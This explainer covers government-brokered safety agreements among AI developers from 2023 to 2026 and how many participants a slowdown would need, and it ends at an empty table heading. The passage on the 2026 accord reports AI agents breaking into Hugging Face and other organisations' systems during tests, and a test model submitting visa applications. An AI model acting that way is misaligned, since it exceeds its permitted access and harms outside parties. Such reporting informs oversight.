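# Government-brokered agreements among AI developers and the minimum number of participants

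## What a government-brokered agreement among AI developers is

A government-brokered agreement among AI developers (*brokered agreement* for short) is a set of common commitments by competing companies, where a government convened the companies, negotiated the terms or guaranteed the commitments. In July 2023, seven American companies accepted safeguards brokered by President Joe Biden's administration (AllSides, *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards*, 2023). In September 2026, six companies and President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). Brokered agreements can also cover matters other than safety. In the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, companies promised that new data centers would not raise household electricity prices (White House, *President Trump Secures Historic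 Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down*, 2026).

All of these agreements are voluntary, and none of them slows AI development. Since the summer of 2026, several of the same companies have argued for a joint slowdown, which raises the question of how many developers would have to take part for it to do any good. The number of signatories doesn't show how much an agreement requires of them, since even one with fifteen may require very little.

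### Frontier developers and pacing

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability then available. In the United States in late 2026, the main ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose Google DeepMind division makes Gemini; Meta; and xAI, Elon Musk's company, which some reports now call SpaceXAI. Axios also counts Microsoft among the top labs, in an article reprinted by Ya Libnan as *AI leaders beg* (2026). In China, DeepSeek and Alibaba are among the best known.

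The word "near" in that definition is vague. A developer's *lag* is the time by which its best model trails the leading model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). This is a rough guess by the head of one of the competing companies, not a measurement. If it is about right, whether the Chinese companies count as frontier developers depends on how many months of lag still count as near.

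Nvidia signed the 2026 accord, but it matters to the race mainly because it sells the chips the others use to train their models. Five of the accord's six signatories are therefore frontier developers.

*Pacing* means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier AI capabilities, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) uses the word in this sense. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also distinguishes pacing from stopping, but says it means accepting slower progress than the company could otherwise make (*We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, Free Press Journal). More than 1,200 employees of frontier developers have signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on the tools for pacing. The signatories do not all agree on its merits. One from Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly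 more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking (*Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, The Decoder).

Much of the urgency comes from *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors, so that each advance can help produce the next. Developers already do this in part. Amodei thinks that current models cannot build a successor without human involvement but may soon be able to.

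### What the term leaves out

A statute binds every developer within its reach, willing or not. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants Congress to pass one because "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (quoted in Ya Libnan). A brokered agreement covers only the developers that agree to it, but it is quicker to obtain. The White House accord came 17 days after Amodei's first essay, whereas Congress had still not passed a statute eleven weeks after the essay.

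The parties to a treaty are governments, and each must then impose the terms on the companies in its territory. In late 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a global pact on human control of AI, which would presumably be a treaty.

A company's own policy can be more detailed than any brokered text, but the company can also rewrite it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared several company policies and found that Anthropic's first deferred deciding when cyberattack capabilities should trigger safeguards, then dropped the category in version 3.0. Policies and brokered agreements overlap, because the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which governments brokered in 2024, call on each company to set out the level of risk it would consider intolerable. The levels that companies published differ so much that outsiders struggle to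 compare them.

A contract between one company and one government agency differs from a brokered agreement because the company has obligations to the agency but none to its rivals. Wccftech's *Sovereign AI Plays Officially Arrive* reported that the US AI Safety Institute, then part of the Commerce Department, signed separate agreements on research and testing with OpenAI and Anthropic. Its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reached an agreement with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. If the agency had identical contracts with every frontier developer, the practical difference would be much smaller, but a company could still leave without breaking a commitment to the others.

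Rival developers can also make agreements without a government broker. Altman hinted at such a pact in an interview with Oreskovic (2026), *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, would prefer the labs to design pacing mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in.

### What a broker can supply

At the least, a government provides a meeting place. Competitors could meet on their own, but a president's invitation is harder to decline. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the 2026 accord came out of a nearly two-hour lunch meeting at the White House with nearly two dozen executives.

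A broker can also get everyone to sign the same text. Without one, companies choose wording that suits them, which is roughly what they did in the policies that followed Seoul. Companies that did not take part benefit from a common text only if they can read it. In August 2026, another White House meeting, attended by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, led to a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models, but Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government was not publishing the rules.

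Governments can pressure companies to join an agreement as well as invite them. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced a second round of promises and said that officials were moving urgently on regulatory action, so a company deciding whether to sign could expect binding rules either way. The 2026 accord applies little of this pressure, stating only that it "may make sense to codify" the steps later. The threat of regulation also puts little pressure on companies that are asking for it. OpenAI and Anthropic were both asking for regulation by September 2026, when OpenAI urged Congress to impose common rules by the end of December, as StartupCafe's *OpenAI ia în calcul încetinirea dezvoltării inteligenţei artificiale* reported.

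Examples of rewards are weaker. The closest is the Genesis Mission, a presidential order to speed up scientific research with AI, partly by sharing government data sets with universities and private companies. Many AI companies signed memorandums to advance it, according to E&E News' *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives*. The order shows the kind of thing a government can offer, but it is not a case of a government rewarding a safety commitment.

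Legal permission matters most for a slowdown. Antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on, and a promise among rivals to improve their products more slowly looks much like something it forbids. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei has therefore sought a waiver from the US government. Altman has said that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption to begin. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Altman was talking about giving the public confidence in each company's safety work, for example through independent auditors, whom a company can hire without consulting its rivals, while Amodei wants permission for the companies to coordinate. The accord provides for regular meetings on safety standards, and the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* raises the possibility that this provision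 could work as the waiver Amodei asked for, which would make it the most important part of the document.

Finally, a broker can provide a way to check compliance. The accord requires each company to work with an outside auditor, but it sets up no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Private organisations have filled part of the gap. An *embedded evaluator* is an independent examiner with continuing, employee-like access inside a developer. Anthropic pledged to admit such evaluators, Altman promised that OpenAI would match the pledge, and on November 16, 2026 OpenAI signed with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. The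 terms support his criticism, at least for this first phase, because OpenAI grants access to only some of its internal resources, depending on what each evaluation needs.

### Practices and pace

Agreements on practices govern how a developer works, such as what it tests, whom it lets in to audit and which incidents it reports. The 2026 accord is of this kind. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord's four commitments cover internal controls, a team to check them, an outside assessment and a board committee to oversee the rest.

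Agreements on pace limit how fast developers may advance AI. They can restrict training itself, the computing power used for it, or the use of AI models to do AI research. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes an example of the last in Amodei's proposed statute, a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself before using any new model that advances the frontier in research on future models, with an exception for safety work.

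The two kinds of agreement differ in how much a signatory loses when rivals stay out. An audit takes staff time, requires access and causes some embarrassment, but this burden is about the same whether or not a competitor is audited too. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, described the duties in Amodei's plan as "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He was objecting that startups cannot absorb them so easily, but his point also helps to explain why large companies sign agreements on practices with little resistance. Rivals' behaviour still matters to these agreements. Anterola and colleagues argue that when one company adopts weaker safeguards, the others come under pressure to match it. However, that pressure works slowly and does not make the audit itself more burdensome.

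How much a developer loses by delaying depends almost entirely on who else delays. If every frontier developer observes a 90-day wait, each loses some time, but their order stays much the same. If a developer with a three-month lead waits alone, in the worst case it loses the whole lead. The loss would probably be smaller, because Amodei's rule would keep the new model out of research on its successor while people and older models continued that work. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, which Amodei called "very substantial" in such a close race. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker.

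A *non-signatory* is a developer that has not joined an agreement and remains free to continue at full speed. Under an agreement on pace, it advances relative to the signatories. It may also be *free riding*, which means benefiting from the safety that others' restraint provides without restraining itself. Altman reportedly told his staff that some labs might refuse to join a coordinated slowdown.

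A rule about developers' practices can also limit their pace. For example, a required audit can stop training until the model passes. METR, which evaluates AI models, found conditions for halting development in eight of twelve company safety policies, a count that Anterola and colleagues cite. A fair test of whether an agreement governs pace is whether its text can oblige a developer to wait when it would rather continue.

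### Two meanings of participation threshold

A *participation threshold* is the number, list or share of developers that must take part before an agreement has its intended effect. It differs from the capability thresholds in company policies, which are levels of model ability at which a company promises extra safeguards. People use "participation threshold" for two things and often confuse them.

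The minimum number of participants can be written into the agreement, where anyone with a copy can look it up. Under a *minimum-participation clause*, an agreement binds its signatories only once participation reaches a stated level, for instance once five named developers have signed.

The other is an analyst's judgement of how many developers, or which ones, would have to hold back for the frontier to move more slowly. The answer can't be looked up, and competent people will disagree about it. It depends on how far behind each developer is and on what the agreement restricts, and it changes when a new company catches up. Negotiators who write a clause are in effect guessing this number, and they can guess too low. If the clause sets the minimum at three developers but the frontier slows only when five hold back, the obligations will start without slowing the frontier.

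An agreement can depend on a minimum number of participants even if no clause sets one. In the passages of the accord that appear in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the companies commit to the controls "regardless of whether this is required", and they don't make this conditional on a minimum number of signatures. Suppose that the five frontier developers among them added a 90-day wait on the same terms, and that Google then withdrew. The wait would still bind the other four, while the frontier advanced at whatever speed Google chose. Google would have been a *pivotal signatory*, one whose departure takes the agreement below its participation threshold. An analyst who thinks that DeepSeek and Alibaba must also take part would say that the agreement was below the threshold from the first day, even with all five developers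 in it.

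## How governments obtained commitments from AI companies, 2023 to 2025

Between 2023 and 2025, government efforts produced four sets of common commitments: one in the United States, one from Britain and South Korea together, one in China and one in the European Union. None depends on a minimum number of signatories. The lack of a minimum posed little risk to the companies that signed first, because the promises mostly concern their practices rather than how fast they develop AI.

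### The White House commitments of 2023

The Biden administration signed companies up in three rounds, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024, after launching its own AI product. xAI, which Musk announced in July 2023, never joined, and neither did any Chinese company.

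The Biden administration had little to offer the companies except the publicity of a White House event, and most of the pressure came from the prospect of regulation. The companies said they would keep to the commitments until rules on the same issues came into force. Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, and although the Trump administration later rescinded it, nobody withdrew the commitments.

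The companies made eight promises. They would test their models for dangerous abilities, partly with outside experts, and share information about risks with each other and with governments. They would protect their *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to copy it, and pay outsiders who reported flaws. They would also mark AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models could and could not do, study the risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer, but none of the promises limits how fast a company may advance.

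The first round of commitments, in July, covered only models more powerful than any then released, including GPT-4. The second, which eight more companies signed in September, covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best one. Under the July wording, the new signatures would have added very little, because companies like Adobe and Salesforce were unlikely to build a model more powerful than those already released.

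### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Britain held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* explains that, before the summit, the government encouraged developers to publish their safety policies to show how they were carrying out earlier voluntary commitments. At the summit, four developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given governments access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

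At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They offered companies an international stage and gave each signatory until the following summit, in France in February 2025, to publish a safety framework, a policy for managing severe risks from its models. The governments did not visibly threaten legislation. Computer Weekly asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

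Sixteen companies signed at first. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in a database of AI policies, lists all the main American frontier developers, this time including xAI, along with companies such as France's Mistral AI and South Korea's Naver and Samsung. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the sixteen. Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and two more Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records additions to the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the French summit opened.

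DeepSeek and Alibaba did not join. Their absence was not an oversight, since the organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit, according to Singer (2025) in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*.

The Seoul text goes further than the White House one because signatories agree "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risk below their thresholds for intolerable risk. On paper, this makes it the only one of the 2023 and 2024 texts that addresses the pace of AI development.

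Each company chooses its own thresholds, with input from its government "as appropriate", and decides for itself whether a model has crossed them. It may change its approach if it publishes its reasons, so a company that nears a threshold can change it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) criticises voluntary commitments in general because the participants select themselves, define safety and judge their own results.

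The commitments also apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and several signatories were arguably not building any. The total of 20 signatories is therefore larger than the number of developers the promise could ever stop.

### The Chinese commitments of December 2024

Seven months after the Seoul summit, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the industry ministry, led the domestic initiative, and a think tank under the same ministry announced it. There were no foreign signatories. According to Singer, every signatory except Zhipu was new to this kind of promise.

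The government made no public threat or offer, but Singer argues that the ministry's implicit backing gave the promises weight. In 2019 and 2020, the alliance's working groups had also produced recommendations and an industry pledge that became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. So a company deciding whether to sign in 2024 could reasonably guess that some of the text would become law.

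Much of the Chinese text resembles Seoul's, and some of the wording is identical. Signatories promise to test for severe threats, to be open about their models' abilities and limits, and to build internal safety teams. The Chinese text has more on the security of data and infrastructure, and includes a specific commitment on open-source models. It puts much less weight on red lines that a developer must not cross. Singer suggests that the Chinese government, which wanted AI to help the economy, may have seen red lines as too restrictive.

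Singer points out that most makers of powerful generative models had by then signed at least one of the two texts. But OpenAI promised in Seoul to withhold a model whose risks it could not control, and DeepSeek did not make that promise, so adding the two lists of signatories together overstates how many developers had agreed to withhold such models.

### The EU code and the companies that refused it

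The European Union first passed a law, the AI Act of 2024, which places duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU and provides for a code of practice setting out how to meet them. The European Commission's AI Office organized the drafting, and independent experts wrote the code in consultation with the companies and hundreds of other participants. The Commission published it in July 2025, about three weeks before the duties took effect.

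The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies to providers of the most capable models. According to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, these providers must give the AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for risk management.

Mistral and OpenAI were the first large developers to say they would sign. Meta then refused, objecting that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Anthropic and Google later announced that they would still sign, so the agreement did not collapse when a large competitor stayed out. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. The first published list of signatories included no Chinese frontier developer.

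A company that refused the Seoul commitments had no obligations under them, but one that refuses the code must still comply with the AI Act. Meta, which refused the code, has to document its models, follow a copyright policy, publish a summary of its training data and, for its most capable models, assess and reduce systemic risks. A signatory can use the code to show that it meets these duties. Meta must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them, and can expect more questions. xAI can rely on the code for safety but must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

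Under the AI Act, the Commission can also impose fines from August 2026. They can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount. A company that signs therefore gets a simpler relationship with the regulator but has less freedom over its methods. Companies that refuse still have to meet the Act's duties unless they keep their models off the EU market, which is why the code does not need a minimum number of signatories. But the Act does not require any of them to slow down.

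### What the compliance studies measured

Wang and colleagues scored the 16 White House signatories on the eight promises, using public evidence up to the end of 2024. They broke the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and searched the companies' own publications for evidence. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%), and the full team settled the rest. The agreement was only moderate, since two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on vague wording such as "advancing privacy".

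The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The seven companies from the first round averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight from the second. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with governments, which they did through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

The average score for protecting model weights was low, but the study gives it as 17% in its summary and 23% in its results. The figures differ because Palantir has zero in the text and full marks in the tables. The highest average, 92% for marking AI-generated content, is inflated because companies that made no audio or image models received the points automatically. The average was 84% among the eight companies that did make them.

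A zero meant that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence. A company could score zero and still have kept its promise, since only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish, and a company may have good reason to keep secret how it protects its model weights. The scores can also be too high, because the researchers gave credit for a helpful step even when the company also did something that undermined it.

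The easiest Seoul promise to check is whether each company published a safety framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 of the 20 signatories as having published one and six as having published none. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts IBM and Samsung as having failed to meet the commitment, for a total of eight, and notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework.

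Some of the published policies did not include everything the companies had promised. METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the 12 policies, a count that Anterola and colleagues cite, and even fewer set conditions for halting development. Fewer than half of the 20 signatories had therefore published thresholds, which set the Seoul commitments apart from the White House ones. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, reached a similar conclusion when the deadline arrived. Its press release, carried as Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), said that most of the original 16 companies had missed at least one component.

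Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the content of the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. These scores do not measure compliance with the Seoul commitments, which did not require companies to meet the standards of those industries. A hypothetical company that adopted the best provision from the 12 frameworks on each criterion would have scored 51%, so most companies could have promised far more by copying their competitors. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, which is a possible conflict of interest.

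Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, which is roughly what the Seoul thresholds were meant to do. Many frameworks also use the phrase "may consider" for steps such as pausing, so an outsider cannot tell later whether the company kept its commitment.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers some companies that did not sign the commitments at Seoul. A panel of seven experts graded nine developers on evidence up to June 2026. The table lists the panel's grades for safety frameworks beside the earlier scores.

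| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Seoul framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Safety frameworks (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (as Google) | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | C- |
| xAI | did not sign | 16% | D |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | did not sign | signed, none published | D- |
| Alibaba | did not sign | did not sign | D- |
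| Mistral | did not sign | signed, none published | F |
| DeepSeek | did not sign | did not sign | F |

Z.ai signed at Seoul and Alibaba did not, yet they have the same grade. Mistral, which signed, and DeepSeek, which did not, also have the same grade. Whether these four companies had signed therefore indicated little about their grades, though four are too few to prove much, and the panel attributed the Chinese companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation. None of the studies here scored companies against the Chinese commitments.

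Companies also revise their frameworks after publication. The Seoul signatories promised to explain such changes publicly, and *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) tested whether readers could learn of them from the companies' own accounts. The study traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions. For 64% of the material changes, the company's account did not identify both what had changed and in which direction. The figure fell to 30% when a mention of the general type of commitment counted as disclosure. Three-quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies were more likely to leave these unannounced than changes that strengthened one.

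Zhu, the sole author, used an AI model for the first round of coding, and no second person coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The differences between companies are easier to verify. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy of every revision since version 2.2 of its policy. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, which looks like a clear breach of what it signed at Seoul.

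The most important retreat was from pledges to pause unilaterally. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped these pledges, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. In those cases, the companies in effect added a participation condition to the original commitment.

All of this evidence comes from documents, so it cannot establish whether companies do what the documents say. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without the evaluation results it had promised in its framework. Outsiders could spot that failure because the results were supposed to be published, but they would find it much harder to discover that a company had skipped an internal test. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes independent reviews to fill this gap, and notes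 that Anthropic and G42 had already committed to commissioning them. These studies also could not establish what the companies would have done without the agreements.

### The objection that companies promised only existing practice

Governments gained very little if companies committed only to what they were already doing. There is good evidence that the leading developers did this. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had safety frameworks before Seoul, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, describes the Seoul commitments as drawing on them. Wang and colleagues suspect something similar happened in Washington, where companies in the first round of 2023 scored higher than those in the second. They doubt that extra time explains the difference, because companies in both rounds had more than 15 months to produce evidence. They guess that the first-round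 companies' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

The objection fits the other signatories poorly. If the White House text had only recorded existing practice, the average score should have been far above 53%, even allowing for what companies keep private. Eight of the 20 Seoul signatories never published a framework that fits the description, so they could not have been promising an existing one. Critics often say both that the promises were empty and that companies broke them. The first complaint can be fair mostly about the leaders, which had little to change, and the second mostly about the other companies, many of which did not change enough.

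The companies between these groups did something new. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first published policy to September 2023. Three companies had one when the Seoul summit opened, and 12 did by the following year. Several of the nine new policies, including Meta's and Microsoft's, appeared in the days before the February 2025 deadline. Some of those companies might have written a policy anyway, but the timing suggests that the commitment at least led them to publish sooner.

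A common text can also be useful later, even if the first signatories change nothing. Researchers could compare 12 companies because they had all produced the same kind of document. Legislators could also build on it. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework. According to the law's findings, reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice", but not all of them reported consistently enough. A company can now be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, according to Stelling and colleagues, though what counts as a violation is still unclear.

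This is the best argument for the voluntary agreements, though it does not show that Seoul was necessary. California could have written the same law after reading only the first three frameworks. It would have had more trouble calling three frameworks an industry practice, so the extra nine probably helped with that. A drawback of the law is that a developer that can be fined for breaking its own promises has a reason to promise less the next time it revises them. Most of the changes that Zhu traced reduced what developers promised, but the study did not test whether the prospect of fines was the cause.

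## The White House accord of September 2026 and its first deadlines

All five American frontier developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Four of them had also signed the White House commitments of 2023, which xAI never joined. In the one-page accord, the companies promised to control and audit their models but did not promise to build models more slowly.

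### From the summer's break-ins to the signing

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI *agents*, systems in which a model carries out long tasks by itself. During the testing, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR found that about 700 agents took part. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

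The White House had other reasons to act. Communities across the country were opposing new data centers, and midterm elections were due on 3 November. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in mid-September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said slowing AI development would be good, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

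Amodei wanted the leading developers to slow down, and Altman and Musk had also called for letting safety measures catch up. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia played down the danger of runaway AI and stressed each company's responsibility for its own products, as AP's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported. Trump was closer to Zuckerberg and Huang, and earlier on the day of the signing he promised never to "stifle" the technology's growth.

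The accord seems to have started with Zuckerberg. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a conversation the week before, when Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for Chinese president Xi Jinping. They discussed concerns over AI regulation, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact With Trump* (2026). Zuckerberg then approached Huang about a set of principles that the main companies could accept before they next met Trump. He sent a draft to other executives, and Huang helped win their support.

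This account rests on several anonymous sources. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, explains that one person gave the story to Semafor, Gold's outlet, and two more confirmed it. Politico then spoke to five people familiar with the meeting, who described Zuckerberg as the chief architect. Meta declined to comment. Two of Politico's sources said Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text before the lunch.

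If that is right, the government did some of the negotiating, but it mainly contributed the invitation and the president's signature. Zuckerberg's role also helps explain the accord's content. Its opening principle, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", is close to what he and Huang had been arguing. Amodei gave up little by signing, since Anthropic had already pledged to admit outside evaluators, but he did not get a slowdown. He told reporters that the mechanism for dealing with the risks was "still under discussion".

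The executives settled the accord over lunch in the East Room of the White House, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent present. Trump then led them out to the driveway and took questions for about half an hour. He called the agreement "almost like a constitution" and "morally binding", and published the text on his social media site that night.

### Six signatures, five frontier developers

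The chief executives of Google, Meta, Anthropic and Nvidia signed for their companies, and Musk signed for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed instead of Altman, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

Nvidia is the exception among the signatories because it supplies chips, while the commitments apply to companies that train and deploy frontier models and none of them concerns chips. A promise by Nvidia to sell only to developers with working safety controls might have affected the race more than any other company's signature, because both its own customers and its rivals' would have had to take notice.

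Several companies sent representatives to the lunch but did not sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and two executives from the software company Palantir. Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir had signed the 2023 commitments, so they were not opposed to voluntary promises in principle.

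Zuckerberg wrote afterwards that the leaders of "every major American lab" had committed themselves. Microsoft was not part of the agreement, so his claim is true only if Microsoft is not a major lab, and Axios counts it among the top labs. Its absence probably does little harm to an agreement about audits, particularly as Microsoft has separately agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate its models before release.

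### What the companies promised

The companies committed to four "layers of controls and audits". Under the first, each company monitors its models' capabilities and *alignment*, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It must also ensure that its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", a clear response to the summer's break-ins. The monitoring covers training as well as deployment. This is sensible, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had broken into other systems during tests, and a promise about products already on sale would not have covered those tests.

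The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". Because the company decides what they are intended to do, an auditor could truthfully report that weak controls were working as designed.

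The fourth layer is an independent committee of the board of directors. It receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and it must ensure that the company fixes what they find. Business Standard describes the aim as moving safety beyond the engineering teams and making the board ultimately responsible for it. This could matter when an audit finds a problem just before an important release, because managers would have to answer to directors who had seen the auditor's report.

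In addition to the four layers, the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices. At those meetings they could eventually set a single standard for every auditor to apply, which would correct the weakness in the audits. The signatories also accepted that writing the steps into law might make sense over time.

The accord appears to have no minimum-participation clause, no withdrawal terms and no limit on pace. The long passages quoted in The Western Journal and the detailed summary in Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* include none of these, and a one-page document has little room for more terms. Stan also reports that the accord sets no penalties or timeline.

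The accord sets no minimum number of participants, but this matters little for audits, which remain useful when a competitor refuses them. The lack of a withdrawal term is a bigger problem. A company that loses interest has no notice period and no set procedure for telling the others, so it could remain a signatory in name while doing very little. The Seoul commitments at least require companies to publicly explain any changes to their approach.

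The duty to fix problems comes closest to a limit on pace. A board committee could reasonably decide that a company should stop training a model until its engineers had fixed a dangerous fault. But the quoted passages set no time limit for repairs and do not require a company to stop training in the meantime, so the accord remains an agreement on practices.

### The Super Intelligence Force

At the signing, Trump said he was considering a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". In October, a task force called the Super Intelligence Force took on that role. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, is a vice chair. The other two officials in charge are Andrew Ferguson and Scott Kupor.

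The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It then had 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, whose co-chair, Sacks, had objected to Amodei's plan. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and the control and accountability of models.

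Clayton runs a working group on the accord with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Michael is building a system through which developers will warn the government early about breaches, hacks and *jailbreaks* (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

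The leaders warned that late notification and inadequate repairs "will not be tolerated", but Stan cites a Bloomberg report that the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. A company that reports an incident late therefore knows that the task force will object, but does not know what it would do next. So far the task force has acted as a convener, setting a timetable and collecting information. The outside auditors and the boards are supposed to do the checking.

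### The deadlines set in December

On 3 December, nine weeks after the signing, members of the task force met representatives of all six signatories and set the accord's first deadlines. The table compares the September promises with the dates in the White House's statement, as CNA (2026) quotes it from a Reuters report.

| Part of the accord | Promise in September | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
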